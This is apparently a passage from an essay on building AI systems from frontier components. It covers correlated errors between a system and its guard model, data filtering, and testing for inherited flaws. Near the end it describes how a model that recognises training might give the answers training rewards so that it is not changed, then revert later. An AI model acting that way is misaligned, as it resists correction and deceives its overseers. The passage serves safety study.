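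A guard model from a different company is only somewhat less likely to make the same errors as the model it checks. On Helm, after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation above average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where more was known about each model, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture another 8, while high accuracy added 5.

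Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel and colleagues likewise found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If a builder replaces both the system and its guard with the strongest models available, the guard may therefore become less independent with each upgrade. However, both studies used questions with fixed answers, and neither tested whether two models would overlook the same harmful action by an agent. The studies also can't establish what causes the similarity, so a builder shouldn't assume that changing the architecture or the supplier will remove it.

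### When the related guard is the better choice

The ranking of the three guards could change if their miss rates change. If an old independent guard's miss rate rises from 30 to more than 60 per cent when the component improves, the related guard becomes the better choice, provided the builder upgrades the related guard along with the component.

Some errors also matter more than others. Of the 1,000 errors the system makes in 100,000 tasks, perhaps ten are serious. Suppose the related guard misses 60 per cent of errors overall but only 5 per cent of the serious ones, because its developer trained it to notice them. It then lets through 0.5 serious errors on average, whereas an independent guard that misses 30 per cent of all errors, serious or not, lets through three.

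False alarms can also reverse the ranking. In the same 100,000 tasks, suppose the independent guard wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct results and the related guard 0.1 per cent. The independent guard then raises 2,680 alarms, of which 700 are real errors, while the related guard raises 499, of which 400 are real. If people have time to check only 500 alarms and let the rest through, they will find about 131 errors with the independent guard and 400 with the related one.

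A builder has to measure these rates on tasks with known correct results, because errors that a guard misses would otherwise go undetected. With an error rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 tasks contain only about ten errors, too few to distinguish the guards reliably. With 10,000 tasks there are about 100 errors, and each estimated miss rate has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 60 per cent.

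### Removing flaws before they reach the design

Filtering the pretraining data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch without text on subjects related to biological weapons. They reported no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of further training on text about those subjects. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection in a system that searches the web.

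Tice and colleagues also found that filtering barely reduced general ability. After post-training, their filtered model averaged 48 per cent on seven tests, compared with 49 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But filtering worked less well on tendencies than on knowledge, and adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing discussion of AI did. Perhaps a model whose training text never showed an AI facing a temptation has no examples to draw on when a test presents that situation.

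Few builders can filter pretraining data, because it requires a new pretraining run. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end chip, even though the models were far below the frontier. A builder who depends on someone else's base model has to persuade its developer to filter the data.

Adding documents about well-behaved AI is more practical, since it also works on a base model that already exists. Tice and colleagues trained such a model on a further billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents of this kind. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Its average ability score fell from 49 to 47 per cent. On METR's curve, that is a retained share r of about 0.88, or a delay of three to four weeks if the frontier doubles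 every four months. The loss was larger on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 53 to 47 per cent.

### Comparing the component with the finished design

A builder can find out which flaws a design has inherited by running the component and the finished design on the same tests and comparing the results case by case. Suppose the component fails 100 of 1,000 tests and the finished design fails 40. The totals show an improvement but not where the remaining failures came from. If the component also failed 35 of those 40 tests, then the safety measure fixed 65 failures and introduced five, and the design probably inherited most of its flaws.

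If only four of the 40 had been among the component's failures, the overlap would be no more than expected by chance, since the component failed a tenth of all the tests. The builder would then suspect their own retraining or scaffold. Models can answer the same test differently each time, so the builder needs to run each test several times before assigning a failure to one group or the other.

The base model, if available, makes a useful third comparison. A flaw that appears there probably comes from the pretraining text, while one that appears only in the finished component probably comes from its developer's post-training. Starting again from the base model could remove a post-training flaw, but would also lose whatever capability post-training added.

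### Whether familiar components are safer

Supporters of building from frontier models can reply that a widely used component is at least familiar. Thousands of researchers test it, and its millions of users expose faults too rare to appear in a few thousand tests. A new design may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

This is a good argument for using an unchanged component in a filter or a scaffold. It is weaker once the builder retrains the model, because emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of narrow training can change behaviour in areas it wasn't meant to affect. Public experience with the component also helps only if users recognise its faults and report them. They will notice much sooner when a program doesn't run than when advice has a consistent slant.

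Wide use also carries a risk, because the same flaw can affect many systems at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. When the employers used models chosen at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the 20 rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably wrong for the job, so not all of this agreement was error. But if the models all ranked an applicant too low for the same reason, no employer would have interviewed that person.

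### Dispositions that tests can miss

A more serious objection is that a model could pass every test and still behave badly later. In the wolf experiment, for example, a harmless preference was strong under one system prompt and nearly undetectable without it. Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with similar scores on a test of their own preference passed on very different amounts of it to their students. A test of a model's statements about itself may therefore miss something that affects other models trained on its output.

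The worry is greater if a model can tell when it is being trained or tested. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that such a model might give the answer that training rewards, even if it would otherwise answer differently, because this protects it from being changed. It can then go back to its own answer after training. They cite Anthropic's report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". This is evidence of the ability, but a builder would need further tests to know whether a particular model uses it.

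Builders are more likely to catch such differences if they run the same task under several system prompts, including the exact one users will see, and take some tests from real work. They can also examine the changes inside a model instead of its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified the traits a student model had acquired from what LoRA training had added to its parameters, without needing the training data. This method could help builders check their own retraining, but it can't reveal a disposition the component already had when they received it.

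The best protection against those dispositions is a limit that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. For example, a model with no access to a bank account can't empty it, even if testing missed a flaw. Such limits do little when a person acts on a dishonest answer, so a builder who relies on the model's advice still needs a guard or an independent source.

The objection also applies to a design trained from scratch. Its builders still have to rule out hidden dispositions by testing or by theory, and the theorem behind Scientist AI depends on quantities that nobody can yet compute. Training from scratch would avoid the particular habits of today's frontier models, but the builders would have far less experience of how the new model behaves in use.
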